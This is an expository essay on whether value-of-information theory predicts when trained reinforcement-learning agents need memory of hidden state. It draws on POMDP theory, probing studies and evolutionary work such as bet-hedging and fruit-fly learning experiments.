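# Does value-of-information theory predict when a trained AI agent must model hidden world state, and when a reactive heuristic suffices?

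## Hidden state, memory and the value of information

Value-of-information theory, a part of decision theory, measures how much better a decision-maker does, on average, by learning something before choosing. Economists use it to estimate what forecasts are worth, and evolutionary biologists use it to ask when an animal benefits from sensing and remembering its surroundings. The same question arises for artificial agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent might respond only to what it currently observes, or it might also keep an estimate of what it cannot observe. Keeping an estimate requires extra machinery, and the estimate can be wrong, so it would be useful to know in advance which kind of agent training will produce.

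Many of these agents come from reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to raise the return. The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with a reward *t* steps ahead weighted by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore note in their 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, that γ can stand for the probability of living another step, which brings the return close to the payoffs biologists work with. Nobody tells the agent what to remember or, as they stress, which action would have been best.

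### Acting on a world one cannot fully see

The standard model of an agent with incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied methods from operations research to such problems in artificial intelligence. When the world is in state *s*, the agent takes an action *a* and receives a reward r(s, a), and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent then receives an observation *o* with probability P(o | s′), but it never sees the state directly. A hidden variable is any feature of the state that affects outcomes and that the current observation does not reveal.

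"Markov" means that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, so earlier history adds no information. Observations lack this property because two moments can look identical but lead to different futures. An agent may be able to tell such moments apart using the past.

What the past can tell is summed up in the belief: the probability distribution over hidden variables given everything the agent has observed and done. Bayes' rule updates it. If the belief was b(s), and the agent then took action *a* and saw *o*, the new belief is

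b′(s′) = P(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each new state s′ by applying the world's dynamics to the old belief. The factor P(o | s′) then gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and the denominator rescales the result so that the probabilities add to 1. An agent that acts on the belief alone can do as well as one that uses its entire history. "Belief" is a technical term here for a quantity that an outside analyst can compute from the history. Whether anything inside the agent resembles it is an empirical question.

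At the other extreme, a reactive policy chooses the action from the current observation alone. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) uses "memoryless" and "reactive" as synonyms. A reactive policy may be random. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe an agent on its way from an office to a printer that may land in either of two places that both look like "hall" but call for different moves. Any fixed response to "hall" is wrong in one of them, which makes the average time to reach the printer infinite. The best reactive policy goes east with probability 2 − √2, or about 0.6, and west otherwise, so it eventually reaches the printer. An agent that knew which hall it was in would not need to randomize.

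Memory is any internal state that an agent carries from one step to the next, such as a stored observation, a counter, or the activity a recurrent network feeds back into itself. An agent has a hidden-state model if its memory carries information about a hidden variable beyond what the current observation gives. A transition model is knowledge of how the world's state changes after each action. In the update formula, b(s) is the estimate of the present state and P(s′ | s, a) is the transition model. A chess program has a transition model but needs no hidden-state model, because the whole position is on the board. A device that counts how often a coin has landed heads has a hidden-state model, in the form of an estimate of the coin's bias, but cannot predict what any action would do. Writers on AI use "world model" for both, but evidence that an agent has one does not show that it has the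 other.

### What information is worth

Suppose that the payoff u(a, h) of an action depends on a hidden variable *h*. Without further information, the agent does best by taking the action with the highest average payoff under its present belief. If a signal *x* arrives first, it can choose afresh for each value of the signal. The value of information is the difference between the two expected payoffs:

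VoI = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, h) | x] ] − maxₐ E[u(a, h)]

When the signal fully reveals *h*, the first term becomes E[maxₐ u(a, h)], and the difference is the value of perfect information. With a noisy signal, the difference is the value of imperfect information, which is never larger. Neither value can be negative if the agent can ignore the signal without penalty.

In an example from De Lara and Gossner's *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019), there are two possible conditions. One action yields 3 in the first and 0 in the second, a safe action yields 2 in both, and a third yields 0 in the first and 2.5 in the second. At even odds the safe action is best, with a payoff of 2. Perfect information would raise the average payoff to 2.75, so it is worth 0.75. But the safe action stays best for any probability of the second condition between 1/3 and 4/5. A signal that can only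 move that probability from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6 is therefore worth nothing, even if it is truthful and relevant. De Lara and Gossner prove that information has zero value exactly when some action that was optimal beforehand remains optimal after every signal the agent might receive.

The value of memory applies the same subtraction to a whole course of action. The current observation is what the agent has anyway, and the rest of its history is the extra information:

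value of memory = (best expected return using the whole history) − (best expected return using only the current observation)

The value of memory is more than a sum of one-step values, because an agent with memory can also seek information that will be useful later. What an observation implies about the state also depends on how often the agent visits each state, and therefore on its policy, as van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025) work out in detail in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*. Changing a reactive policy at one step can thus change the best response to the same observation at another. For this reason, finding the best reactive policy is NP-hard. Finding the best history-using policy is harder still, so exact values of memory are available mainly for small problems.

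On small problems, memory often adds only modest value, although theorists had tended to dismiss reactive policies because they do arbitrarily badly on some constructed tasks. Cohen and Parmentier (2022), in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs*, computed the best memoryless policies for a public library of test problems and found them within 20% of the optimum on 60% of the instances. Over 20 steps the shortfall was 0.0% on an aircraft-identification task and 122% on the "tiger" problem, in which an agent hears unreliable hints about which of two doors hides a tiger. (A shortfall above 100% means that the reactive policy loses on average where a gain might be possible.) They measured the shortfall against an upper bound on the optimum, which overstates the loss. But they also let the policy differ from one time step to the next, which requires a clock, a small form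 of memory, so a strictly reactive agent could do worse than their figures suggest.

### When memory should pay

These definitions imply that an agent benefits from tracking a hidden variable when three conditions hold: the variable's value changes which action is best, past observations provide information about it that the current observation does not, and the gain in return outweighs the resources needed to get and keep that information. If any condition fails, a reactive policy suffices. This prediction concerns the best available policy. Training may not find that policy, or may learn more than it requires, so the prediction needs testing.

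Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, give the prediction a quantitative form. They use mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. Let Θ be a label saying which of N actions is the right one, Y the current observation and Z the contents of memory. Let E be the event that the agent faces a critical decision, one in which any wrong action costs at least η. Then the loss from limited memory, relative to an agent with its full history, is at least

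γᵗ · η · P(E) · [H(Θ | Y, E) − I(Θ; Z | Y, E) − 1] / log₂ N

or zero if the bracket is negative. H is the uncertainty about the right action that remains after the current observation, and I is the part of it that the best memory of the allowed size could remove. The loss thus grows with the stakes, with how often the critical decision arises, and with what neither the present view nor the memory settles. If the current observation identifies the right action, H is zero and no memory is needed. The bound is loose for small choices. With only two candidate actions the bracket can never be positive, and the formula gives no guarantee of any loss at all.

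For one task they calculate the loss exactly. A hidden position drifts at random around a ring of K places, and the agent earns 1 at each step for naming it correctly. With probability *q* a beacon shows the position; otherwise the agent sees only the size of the latest shift. With B bits of memory, where 2ᴮ divides K, the loss is γ(1 − q)/(1 − γ) · (1 − 2ᴮ/K). With 16 places, a beacon one time in five and a discount factor γ of 0.9, an agent with full history earns 10. With no memory the loss is 6.75, which is the value of memory in this task. Two bits reduce the loss to 5.4, and four bits, enough to name all 16 places, eliminate it. As the beacon becomes more frequent, the value of memory shrinks towards zero, even though the reward still depends on the position as much as before.

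Even when an agent benefits from memory, that memory doesn't have to hold a full belief about the hidden state. *Divide-and-Remember* (2026), on memory for robot-control models, requires only that, given the current observation and the memory, the rest of the history carries no further information about which action an expert would take. A full belief also distinguishes between histories that call for the same action, and training for reward alone gives an agent no direct reason to keep those distinctions.

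### A worked example: looking again at something fixed

A hidden variable is fixed at one of two equally likely values. At each step the agent gets a new observation of it, which is correct with probability 0.7, independently of the other observations. The agent then guesses the value and earns 1 if the guess is correct. A reactive policy can rely only on the current observation, so it earns 0.7 per step on average.

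Suppose the agent also remembers one earlier look. With probability 0.58 the two looks agree, and the belief in the value they indicate rises to 0.49/0.58, or about 0.845, but the agent would have named that value anyway. With probability 0.42 they disagree, and the belief returns to 0.5, so either answer is equally good. Expected accuracy is 0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.7, the same as without memory. This case meets De Lara and Gossner's condition, because following the current look is optimal before the agent takes the earlier look into account and remains optimal whatever that look showed, although it only ties with the alternative when the two disagree.

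An agent that remembers two earlier looks can take the majority of those and the current one. It then overrules the current look only when both earlier looks contradict it. This corrects an error with probability 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.147 and introduces one with probability 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.063, so accuracy rises by 0.084, from 0.7 to 0.784.

If remembering the two looks lowers the payoff by *c* per step, memory breaks even at *c* = 0.084, or 0.042 for each look. The table shows net payoffs for two values of *c* on either side of that point.

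| Earlier looks remembered | Accuracy | Net payoff at 0.02 per look | Net payoff at 0.05 per look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.680 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.784 | 0.744 | 0.684 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.724 | 0.634 |
| 4 | 0.837 | 0.757 | 0.637 |

With a penalty of 0.02 per remembered look, the agent should remember four looks. At 0.05 it should remember none, because the average gain per look is highest at two looks and is below the penalty even there. The net value of memory also depends on its form. Storing every look separately is wasteful. Since the variable never changes, a running count of how many looks showed each value is enough to compute the exact belief, and an agent with such a counter approaches perfect accuracy over a long episode.

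The gain from remembering two earlier looks depends on how reliable each look is. The gain is zero when looks are pure noise, because they carry no information, and also when they are perfect, because the current look already reveals the variable. It peaks at about 0.096, when each look is right 79% of the time. If the variable were redrawn at every step, memory would add nothing at any reliability.

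The gain from a single remembered look is zero for some payoffs but not others. Suppose that correctly naming the first value pays 2 and correctly naming the second still pays 1. When the current look favours the second value and the earlier one favoured the first, the odds are even, so the agent should switch to naming the first value because it pays more. With these payoffs, one remembered look raises the expected payoff from 1.05 to 1.155.

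The example also shows that a measurement in bits is not enough to tell whether an agent had reason to store something. Given the current look, one earlier look supplies a further 0.10 bits about the hidden variable, but with equal payoffs those bits are worth nothing. Radner and Stiglitz showed in 1984 that a little information may have no value. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows how far this depends on the form the information takes. Even a tiny quantity has positive value if the decision-maker gets the most useful signal available for that quantity, but a small quantity is almost always worthless if it gets the least useful one. In the example, 0.10 bits could instead come from a reminder that reveals the truth about 11% of the time and is otherwise blank, and that reminder would be worth 0.034 per step.

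### Comparing returns and reading internal activity

Researchers test whether memory helps by training agents with and without it and comparing their returns. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) call a task memory-improvable if agents with more information about the state outperform agents with less, other things being roughly equal. In their version of Battleship, the least informative observation shows only whether the last shot hit, a richer one shows the record of all shots, and the fullest shows the ships. With good memory, an agent that sees only the last result can match one that sees the full record, but generally not one that sees the ships, because past shots don't reveal where all of them are. The difference in return between agents that see everything and agents that see little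 is therefore an upper bound on the value of memory, just as the value of perfect information is an upper bound on the value of imperfect information.

Agents with and without memory often differ in more than the information available to them. In simulated walking tasks, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent networks without access to the body's velocity outperformed memoryless networks given the full state. The recurrent networks had less information, so the type of network and the details of training must account for the difference.

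*Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) separates these influences by building each game in two versions, one fully visible and one partly hidden. The drop in a memory agent's return from the visible to the hidden version measures how well it recovers what it cannot see. The difference between agents with and without memory on the visible version, where memory isn't needed, measures the side effects of the memory itself, which are one drawback of giving a trained network memory. Two designs earned almost the same return on the hidden games, 0.469 and 0.471, but one was better at recovering hidden state by 0.090 and had side effects that were worse by 0.091.

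Return comparisons also do not show what the memory contains. To find out, researchers use a probe, a small model trained to predict a given variable from a network's internal activity. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method as it developed in the study of language models. To probe an agent, researchers record its internal activity alongside the true value of the hidden variable, fit the probe on some episodes and test it on others. The result is evidence of a hidden-state model only if the probe predicts the variable better than a similar probe given only the current observation. Otherwise, the internal activity may only be encoding what the agent currently observes.

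A probe can read a variable that the agent does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activity can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never uses. For example, a probe could recover the stored look from the agent with one remembered look, and so learn something about the hidden variable, even though the agent's best action does not depend on that look. Trained agents can also respond to history they don't need. Wang and colleagues found that agents' estimates of future reward depended on frames from much earlier in the episode, even in fully visible games, where only the present frame matters.

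Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out what information it uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) did this by breaking a model's activity into separate features and deleting some of them. Deleting features that both the model and a probe used changed the model's output far more often than deleting the same number of features that only the probe used. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects, replacing activity at chosen points with activity from a different image. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the network representing the objects, but replacing that activity did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, but the same replacement flipped the answer. A successful probe therefore shows that information is present but not that any action depends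 on it, and a failed probe is only weak evidence that an agent tracks nothing.

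## What evolutionary theory predicts, and a test on fruit flies

### Reproductive value

For an animal, the payoff that counts is reproduction, but most of what it does in a day has no immediate effect on the number of its offspring. A small bird that finds a seed in winter has only gained some energy. In the 1980s John McNamara and Alasdair Houston, and separately Marc Mangel and Colin Clark, worked out how to value such a gain. They describe an animal by its state, meaning anything about it that affects its prospects, such as its energy reserves, size or age. The reproductive value of a state is the number of offspring that an animal in that state can expect to leave from then on if it behaves optimally. With *x* for the state and *t* for the time,

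V(x, t) = maxₐ [ offspring now + Σₓ′ P(x′ | x, a) V(x′, t + 1) ]

Biologists solve this equation backwards. They start at a final date, such as the end of a season, and assign a value to each state the animal might be in then. Next they find the best action for each state one day earlier, which gives the values for that day, and repeat this until they reach the present. This method, called dynamic programming, also underlies much of reinforcement learning.

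Suppose that a bird burns one unit of reserves a day, dies if it reaches zero, and needs only to be alive when winter ends. Each day it can either hide, which is safe but brings no food, or forage, with a 10% chance of meeting a fatal predator and, if it escapes, an 80% chance of finding two units. On the last day, a bird with two units should hide, because it is then certain to survive. A bird with one unit must forage, and survives with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. We can use these probabilities to find the best choice a day earlier. If a bird with two units hides with two days left, it falls to one unit and has a 0.72 chance of surviving the winter. If it forages, its chance is 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.72), or about 0.85. It should therefore forage, even though a bird with the same reserves should hide on the last day.

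The bird in this example can sense everything it needs. When something important is hidden, such as how much food the habitat holds, the animal's belief about it becomes part of the state, and the same backward calculation finds the best way to gather and use information. But an animal may not need a separate estimate, because its reserves already reflect how well it has been feeding.

### When ignorance is better

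McNamara and Sasha Dall proved that free information cannot lower an optimal animal's expected reproductive value. Field and Bonsall (2017), in *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial*, restate the proof before looking for exceptions. Let pᵢ be the probability the animal gives to state of nature *i*, and let u* be its best action under those probabilities. An observation *x* changes each pᵢ to qᵢ(x). Suppose the animal makes the observation but takes u* regardless. Under Bayes' rule, the average of qᵢ(x) over all observations is pᵢ, so the animal's expected reproductive value is the same as if it had not looked. If it instead chooses the best action after each observation, its expected reproductive value given that observation is at least as high as with u*, so the value of looking is zero or more.

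The proof assumes that the animal's probabilities are correct. If an animal misjudges how observations relate to the world, an observation can shift its beliefs in the wrong direction and leave it worse off. The proof also assumes that other animals don't react to the animal being informed. If rivals can tell that it is informed and change their behaviour, it may end up worse off.

Field and Bonsall drop the assumption that information is free. They first identify cases in which information is worth nothing. In some, only one observation is possible, as during a temporary absence of predators. In others, such as emergencies, only one action has any chance of success. There are also mixed cases, in which an animal could respond to a cue that never appears, or can detect a cue but has no useful response to it. If collecting the information costs *c*, its net value in all these cases is −*c*,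 so the animal does better to remain ignorant. These conditions are sufficient but much narrower than they need to be. Information is also worthless under De Lara and Gossner's broader condition, that one action stays optimal whatever the signal. Even when information brings a positive gain, ignorance is better if the cost exceeds that gain.

Field and Bonsall apply the idea to sleep. Biologists can easily explain why an animal should keep still when moving is dangerous or pointless. That doesn't explain why it should sleep, and so respond much less to its surroundings, when it could rest and keep watch. If nothing the animal might detect would change its behaviour, and watching uses energy, it should stop watching. Unresponsiveness could therefore be an advantage in itself, even if no vital function requires it, though this doesn't establish that sleep evolved for that reason.

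They also argue that an animal using a rule of thumb can lose from information that takes no effort to get, because the typical change in its expected payoff after an observation may be negative even when the average change is positive. But a drop in expected payoff does not show that the observation harmed the animal. An animal that detects a predator learns that its prospects are worse than it had thought, and it would do no better by acting as though the predator were absent.

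### How much a cue can add to growth

So far the payoff has been an average over possible outcomes. That average can mislead when a whole population experiences the same weather, because a lineage's size after many years is the product of its yearly growth factors. A lineage that multiplies sevenfold in wet years but leaves no survivors in dry ones has a high average growth factor, yet it goes extinct in the first dry year. Over many generations, the lineage with the highest average *logarithm* of yearly fitness comes to dominate.

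Desert annual plants face this problem. If all of a plant's seeds germinate in the same year, one drought can kill them all, and in many species some seeds wait a year or more to germinate. Biologists call this bet-hedging. In *The fitness value of information*, Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010) define the value of a cue about the coming year as the increase in a lineage's long-run growth rate when it can respond to the cue. They prove that this value is at most the mutual information between the cue and the environment.

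Their derivation begins with a case in which every mismatch is fatal. Environment *e* occurs with probability p(e), and a fraction x(e) of the lineage develops the form, or phenotype, suited to it. Those individuals have fitness dₑ and the rest die. The growth rate is

g = Σₑ p(e) log(dₑ x(e)) = Σₑ p(e) log dₑ − H(E) − D(p‖x)

H(E) is the entropy of the environment, a measure of its uncertainty. D(p‖x) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(e) log(p(e)/x(e)), which measures how far the proportions x in which the lineage develops its phenotypes depart from the true probabilities p of the environments. This is the only term the lineage can affect, and it is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. The best strategy is therefore to develop each phenotype in proportion to the probability of its environment, whatever the payoffs dₑ. Growth is then exactly H(E) lower than it would be with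 perfect foresight.

With a cue, the lineage can match its bets to the updated probabilities, and the shortfall becomes H(E | C), the uncertainty that remains after the cue. The payoffs cancel, so the gain is H(E) − H(E | C), which is the mutual information I(E; C).

Most mismatches are not fatal. To cover them, Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues treat each real phenotype as if it were a mixture of imaginary specialists, each of which survives in only one environment. Any strategy then amounts to a set of effective bets on the environments, and the same equation holds with those bets in place of x. The difference is that real phenotypes may not allow the ideal bets. If D₀ is the smallest possible divergence without the cue and D_C the smallest possible average divergence with it, the value of the cue is

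I(E; C) − (D_C − D₀)

To complete the proof, they show that D_C is at least D₀. A lineage could ignore the cue and still produce the same overall mixture of phenotypes as the best strategy that uses it. Averaging the bets in this way cannot move them further from the probabilities, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the averaged strategy's divergence is at most D_C. The best strategy without the cue does at least as well, so D₀ is also at most D_C, and the value cannot exceed I(E; C).

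Both cases can occur with two equally likely environments. In one of the paper's examples, matched phenotypes have fitness 7 and 3.5, and mismatched ones die. In another, matched phenotypes have fitness 5 and 3, and mismatched ones have fitness 1. The table gives the value of a cue that is right 70% of the time and of a perfect cue. Growth is measured in powers of two, so a gain of 1 doubles the factor by which the lineage multiplies each year.

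| Fitness if matched | Fitness if mismatched | Cue accuracy | Information (bits) | Gain in yearly log growth | Gain in average one-year fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 3.5 | 0 | 70% | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.175 |
| 7 or 3.5 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 5 or 3 | 1 | 70% | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.10 |
| 5 or 3 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.646 | 1 |

When a mismatch between phenotype and environment is fatal, each cue is worth exactly the information it carries. When mismatches are survivable, the best strategy without a cue is to develop 62.5% of the lineage into the first phenotype, which gives fitness 3.5 in one environment and 1.75 in the other. The 70% cue is still worth its full 0.119 bits, because the ideal response to either signal is a mix of both phenotypes, which the lineage can produce. A perfect cue is worth only 0.646 bits, because the ideal response would put more than 100% of the lineage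 into one phenotype, and the best the lineage can do is 100%.

### From growth to summed reward

This bound does not apply directly to a reinforcement-learning agent, because such an agent is trained to maximize its average total reward. The last column of the table shows that the same 0.119 bits raise average fitness by 0.175 under one set of payoffs and by 0.10 under the other. An earlier paper with the same title (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2005) shows that when the cue is perfect and mismatches are fatal, the gain in average fitness is the smaller of p₁w₁ and p₂w₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the environments and w₁ and w₂ are the payoffs for matching them. Multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies this gain by ten and leaves the information unchanged. The same change adds log 10 to the growth rate both with and without the cue, so the difference between the two rates does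 not change.

Even for growth, the bound holds only if the whole lineage receives the same cue. Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019), in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells*, prove that a signal each individual senses separately is worth more, on average, than its mutual information, because selection favours the individuals that happened to get a better signal. If each individual gets its own 70% cue in the case with fatal mismatches, 70% of the lineage matches the environment every year, compared with 50% under blind hedging. Yearly growth rises by a factor of 1.4, a gain of 0.485 on the table's scale, which is about four times the information in any one cue.

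A different bound does hold for a single decision with ordinary rewards. Let u(a, h) be the reward for action *a* when the hidden variable is *h*, and let R be the highest possible reward minus the lowest. After a cue *c*, the agent takes the action a_c that is best under the updated probabilities p(h | c). It could have taken a_c without the cue, so its best uninformed payoff is at least what a_c earns under the original probabilities p(h). The cue therefore raises its expected payoff by at most the difference between what a_c earns under p(h | c) and under p(h).

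That difference is at most R times the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, this distance is at most √(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p(h | c) from p(h), in nats (1 bit is about 0.693 nats). The average of D over all cues is the mutual information I, and an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average. So

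value of information ≤ R · √(I/2)

In the earlier guessing task, R is 1 and the first look, which is right 70% of the time, provides 0.082 nats of information, so the bound is 0.203. The actual value is 0.2, because accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.7. For a perfect look, the bound is 0.589 and the value is 0.5. The second look adds 0.069 nats, for a bound of 0.186, but its value, as before, is zero. The value can therefore be close to the bound or zero, depending on whether the information bears on the choice. The bound also covers only one decision. Over many steps, an agent's actions affect what it observes later, and R has to cover the range of total returns, which makes the bound much less useful.

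Because of the square root, a small amount of information can be worth a great deal. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) analyses individuals that switch between two phenotypes while their environment switches between two states. In this model, the marginal value of information is infinite at zero information and falls as information accumulates. In the symmetric case, fitness on a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (perfect information) is 2q − 1, where *q* is the fraction of the time that phenotype and environment match. Matching 70% of the time requires 0.12 bits and yields 40% of the possible gain. This result depends on the two options being equally good beforehand, so that the slightest hint is enough to decide between them.

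Biologists have also asked the reverse question of how little information is enough for a given level of fitness. *Information processing in living systems* (2014) considers a cell that adjusts its enzymes to the nutrients around it. Each nutrient mixture has a best internal setting, but matching it exactly would take unlimited information. The paper applies rate-distortion theory, which engineers use to find how far a signal can be compressed for a given loss of quality, and shows that each average growth rate requires a minimum mutual information between nutrients and internal state. *Minimal informational requirements for fitness* (2021) extends the approach to competition and calculates how much information one population needs to gain a given advantage over another.

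For two equally likely environments, matching the environment with probability *q* requires at least 1 − H(q) bits of information. This is 0.12 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.28 for 80%, 0.53 for 90% and 1 for 100%, so going from 90% to 100% takes almost as much information as going from 50% to 90%. If getting information uses up resources, an animal should usually settle for less than perfect knowledge. An agent that performs well in such a task must get at least the minimum information from somewhere, but it might get it all from its current observation and remember nothing.

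### Where learning is easy and where it pays

These bounds don't account for the time a foraging animal must spend collecting information. In *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior*, Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues (2009) simulated a forager that must decide when to leave each patch of food. Food in a patch runs down as the forager eats, and travel to another patch takes time. The forager should leave when it can expect to do better elsewhere, so it needs to know how good the current patch still is and how good the habitat is on average.

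Their forager times how long it takes to find one unit of food, and leaves when that time exceeds a threshold. In the fixed version, the threshold is inherited and never changes. In the learning version, the forager revises its threshold after each patch:

new threshold = (1 − g) × old threshold + g × (time per unit of food in the last patch, including travel)

A high *g* gives more weight to recent experience. The researchers found the best inherited threshold by dynamic programming, and searched numerically for the best starting threshold and *g* for learners. They defined the value of learning as the difference in food intake between learners and foragers with an inherited threshold. For comparison, they added foragers that were given perfect information about the patch, the habitat or both. Each result came from simulating 2,000 individuals over a season of 4,000 time steps, and they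 repeated the simulations for 182 combinations of conditions.

Learners estimated the habitat most efficiently when food arrived steadily, patches were alike and average conditions stayed the same. But in a habitat that doesn't change, evolution can set the inherited threshold correctly, so learning has no value. Learning helped when the habitat improved over the season, because no single threshold was right all season, even though the changing average was harder to estimate. The same reasoning applies to a trained agent. Whatever stays the same in every training episode can be built into its fixed parameters, so memory is useful only for what differs between episodes or changes within them.

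But change alone did not make learning worthwhile. When food declined over the season, learners did worse than foragers with a fixed threshold. Learners sample most at the start of the season. In an improving habitat, they give up little food while sampling and can use what they learn when food is plentiful, but in a declining habitat they are sampling when food is most plentiful. Noise also reduced the value of learning. If food comes in rare, large items, like the reindeer carcasses an arctic fox might find in early spring, a forager can tell little about a patch from the time between finds. With the noisiest food supplies, even timing the search was worse than leaving every patch after a set period, because the forager too often abandoned good patches after a run of bad luck.

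Differences between patches made it more useful to assess the current patch, but they also made the habitat average harder to learn, because a forager had to visit more patches to estimate it. Rapid change favoured a high learning rate *g* and a short memory, while noise and varied patches favoured averaging over many visits. Eliassen and colleagues found that a more sophisticated rule could improve little on this kind of learning, since learners did nearly as well as foragers that were given the right threshold. They regard their estimates of the value of learning as conservative because they assumed the same conditions every year, which is when inherited thresholds do best.

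### Reliability and fixity in evolving flies

Theorists have long agreed that learning evolves in response to environmental change, but they have meant different things by "change" (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019, *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*). Comparing living species is a weak test because nobody knows exactly what conditions their ancestors faced. An experimenter who breeds fruit flies can set the conditions each generation faces. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, took this approach after separating two parts of change that earlier work had often treated as one.

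Fixity, β, is how consistently the same action is best from one generation to the next. Reliability, ρ, is how well an individual's own experience indicates the best action in its lifetime. In the simplest version of the argument, there are two actions and the better one earns 1. An animal with an inborn preference for the action that is usually better earns β on average, and an animal that follows its experience earns ρ. Learning is therefore favoured when ρ exceeds β, and its value is ρ − β. If one action is best in 80% of generations, experience that is right 70% of the time has no value, although it carries 0.08 bits of information about which action is best. The animal should keep its inborn preference even when experience contradicts it. Environmental change between generations lowers fixity and so favours learning, but change within a lifetime can make experience unreliable and favour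 an inborn preference.

An earlier experiment by Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki covers one extreme of this model. They offered flies two surfaces for laying eggs, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple (Kawecki 2010, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*). For the first three hours, one surface contained quinine, which flies find bitter but cannot smell. The flies then got fresh surfaces without quinine, and the researchers bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. The quinine switched flavours each generation. An inborn preference was therefore right only half the time, while experience was always right, so β was 0.5 and ρ was 1.

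To measure learning, they compared flies trained to avoid pineapple with flies trained to avoid orange. The score was the difference between the two groups in the proportion of eggs laid on orange, so 0 meant no learning and 1 was the maximum. The original population and the unselected control populations showed no detectable learning on this test. All the selected populations evolved a clear response within about two dozen generations. The controls could reach similar scores with enough training, but the selected flies learned faster and remembered for longer. The selected flies still showed a preference after three hours, whereas the controls had lost most of theirs after one.

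Dunlap and Stephens tested the theory more severely by varying reliability and fixity separately. If learning evolved simply because experience was informative, fixity would make no difference. Their populations evolved under different combinations of the two for 30 generations. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) reports in her doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, that the interaction of the two variables determined whether learning or non-learning evolved, as the model had predicted. Reliability alone could not predict the outcome, because its effect depended on how well an inborn preference would already work.

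Their other experiment concerned what animals learn about. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that rats readily associate a taste with later sickness, and sights or sounds with electric shock, but are slow to learn the opposite pairings. The usual explanation is that some pairings were more reliable in the history of the species. Dunlap and Stephens tested this by pairing a bitter taste with odours and with colours, and varying how reliable each kind of pairing was. They combined every level of odour reliability with every level of colour reliability so that they could separate the two effects.

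After 40 generations, flies learned better about whichever cue, odour or colour, had been reliable in their population. *Origins of Knowledge* (2015), a review of what newborn and newly hatched animals know, treats the experiment as support for the idea that past reliability shapes learning abilities. The result is encouraging for value-of-information theory because the theory predicted both whether the flies would learn and which of the two observations they would become better at using.

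After selection on fruit flavours and bitterness, Mery and Kawecki's flies were also better at learning to avoid an odour paired with violent shaking. This suggests a general improvement in learning, but both tasks required flies to learn about odours, so the improvement could apply across kinds of punishment and still be specific to smell.

In all these experiments the researchers measured learning by behaviour, so the results show that past experience changed what the flies did, but not what form the memory took. Follow-up work on Dunlap and Stephens's flies is also limited. Cognition on the Wing's *Experimental evolution of cognition*, a page from Dunlap's laboratory, reports that its members kept some of the evolved populations to study memory mechanisms, gene expression and the drawbacks of learning, but lost them when the laboratory closed during the pandemic.

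### What learning costs a fly

Wild flies evidently have the genetic variation to become better learners within a couple of dozen generations. If better learning had no drawbacks, selection should already have used up that variation. Kawecki attributes the unused potential to such drawbacks, and his group measured several by comparing the selected flies with controls. Selected females had lifespans 15% shorter, and selected males 10% shorter. The females' fecundity was normal when they were young but declined faster with age. In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found the same trade-off in reverse, with populations that had evolved to age slowly being poor learners.

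The shorter lifespan may matter little outside the laboratory, where few flies live to old age. The larvae's weaker ability to compete for food is probably more important. The researchers put eggs from either control populations or populations selected for learning into vials with a standard competitor strain and too little food for all of them. Controls made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, while flies from the selected populations made up about 55% in theirs. Crosses between populations ruled out inbreeding as the cause. The trade-off also held in reverse, as flies that had evolved to grow on very poor food learned less well as adults. However, better learning did not reduce resistance to parasitic wasps.

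The ability to learn harmed the flies in these comparisons whether or not they used it. Using it can do further harm. *Effects of Early-Life Experience on Learning Ability in Fruit Flies* (Durisko and Dukas, 2013) cites experiments in which forming a long-term memory reduced flies' lifespan and fecundity. In cabbage white butterflies too, better learners have fewer eggs, and learning can reduce fecundity further. In the model of reliability and fixity, ρ therefore has to exceed β by more than the loss of fitness from learning before learning can spread. We can't tell from the experiments how large that margin is in nature, because the effect of a shorter life or a weaker larva depends on the environment.

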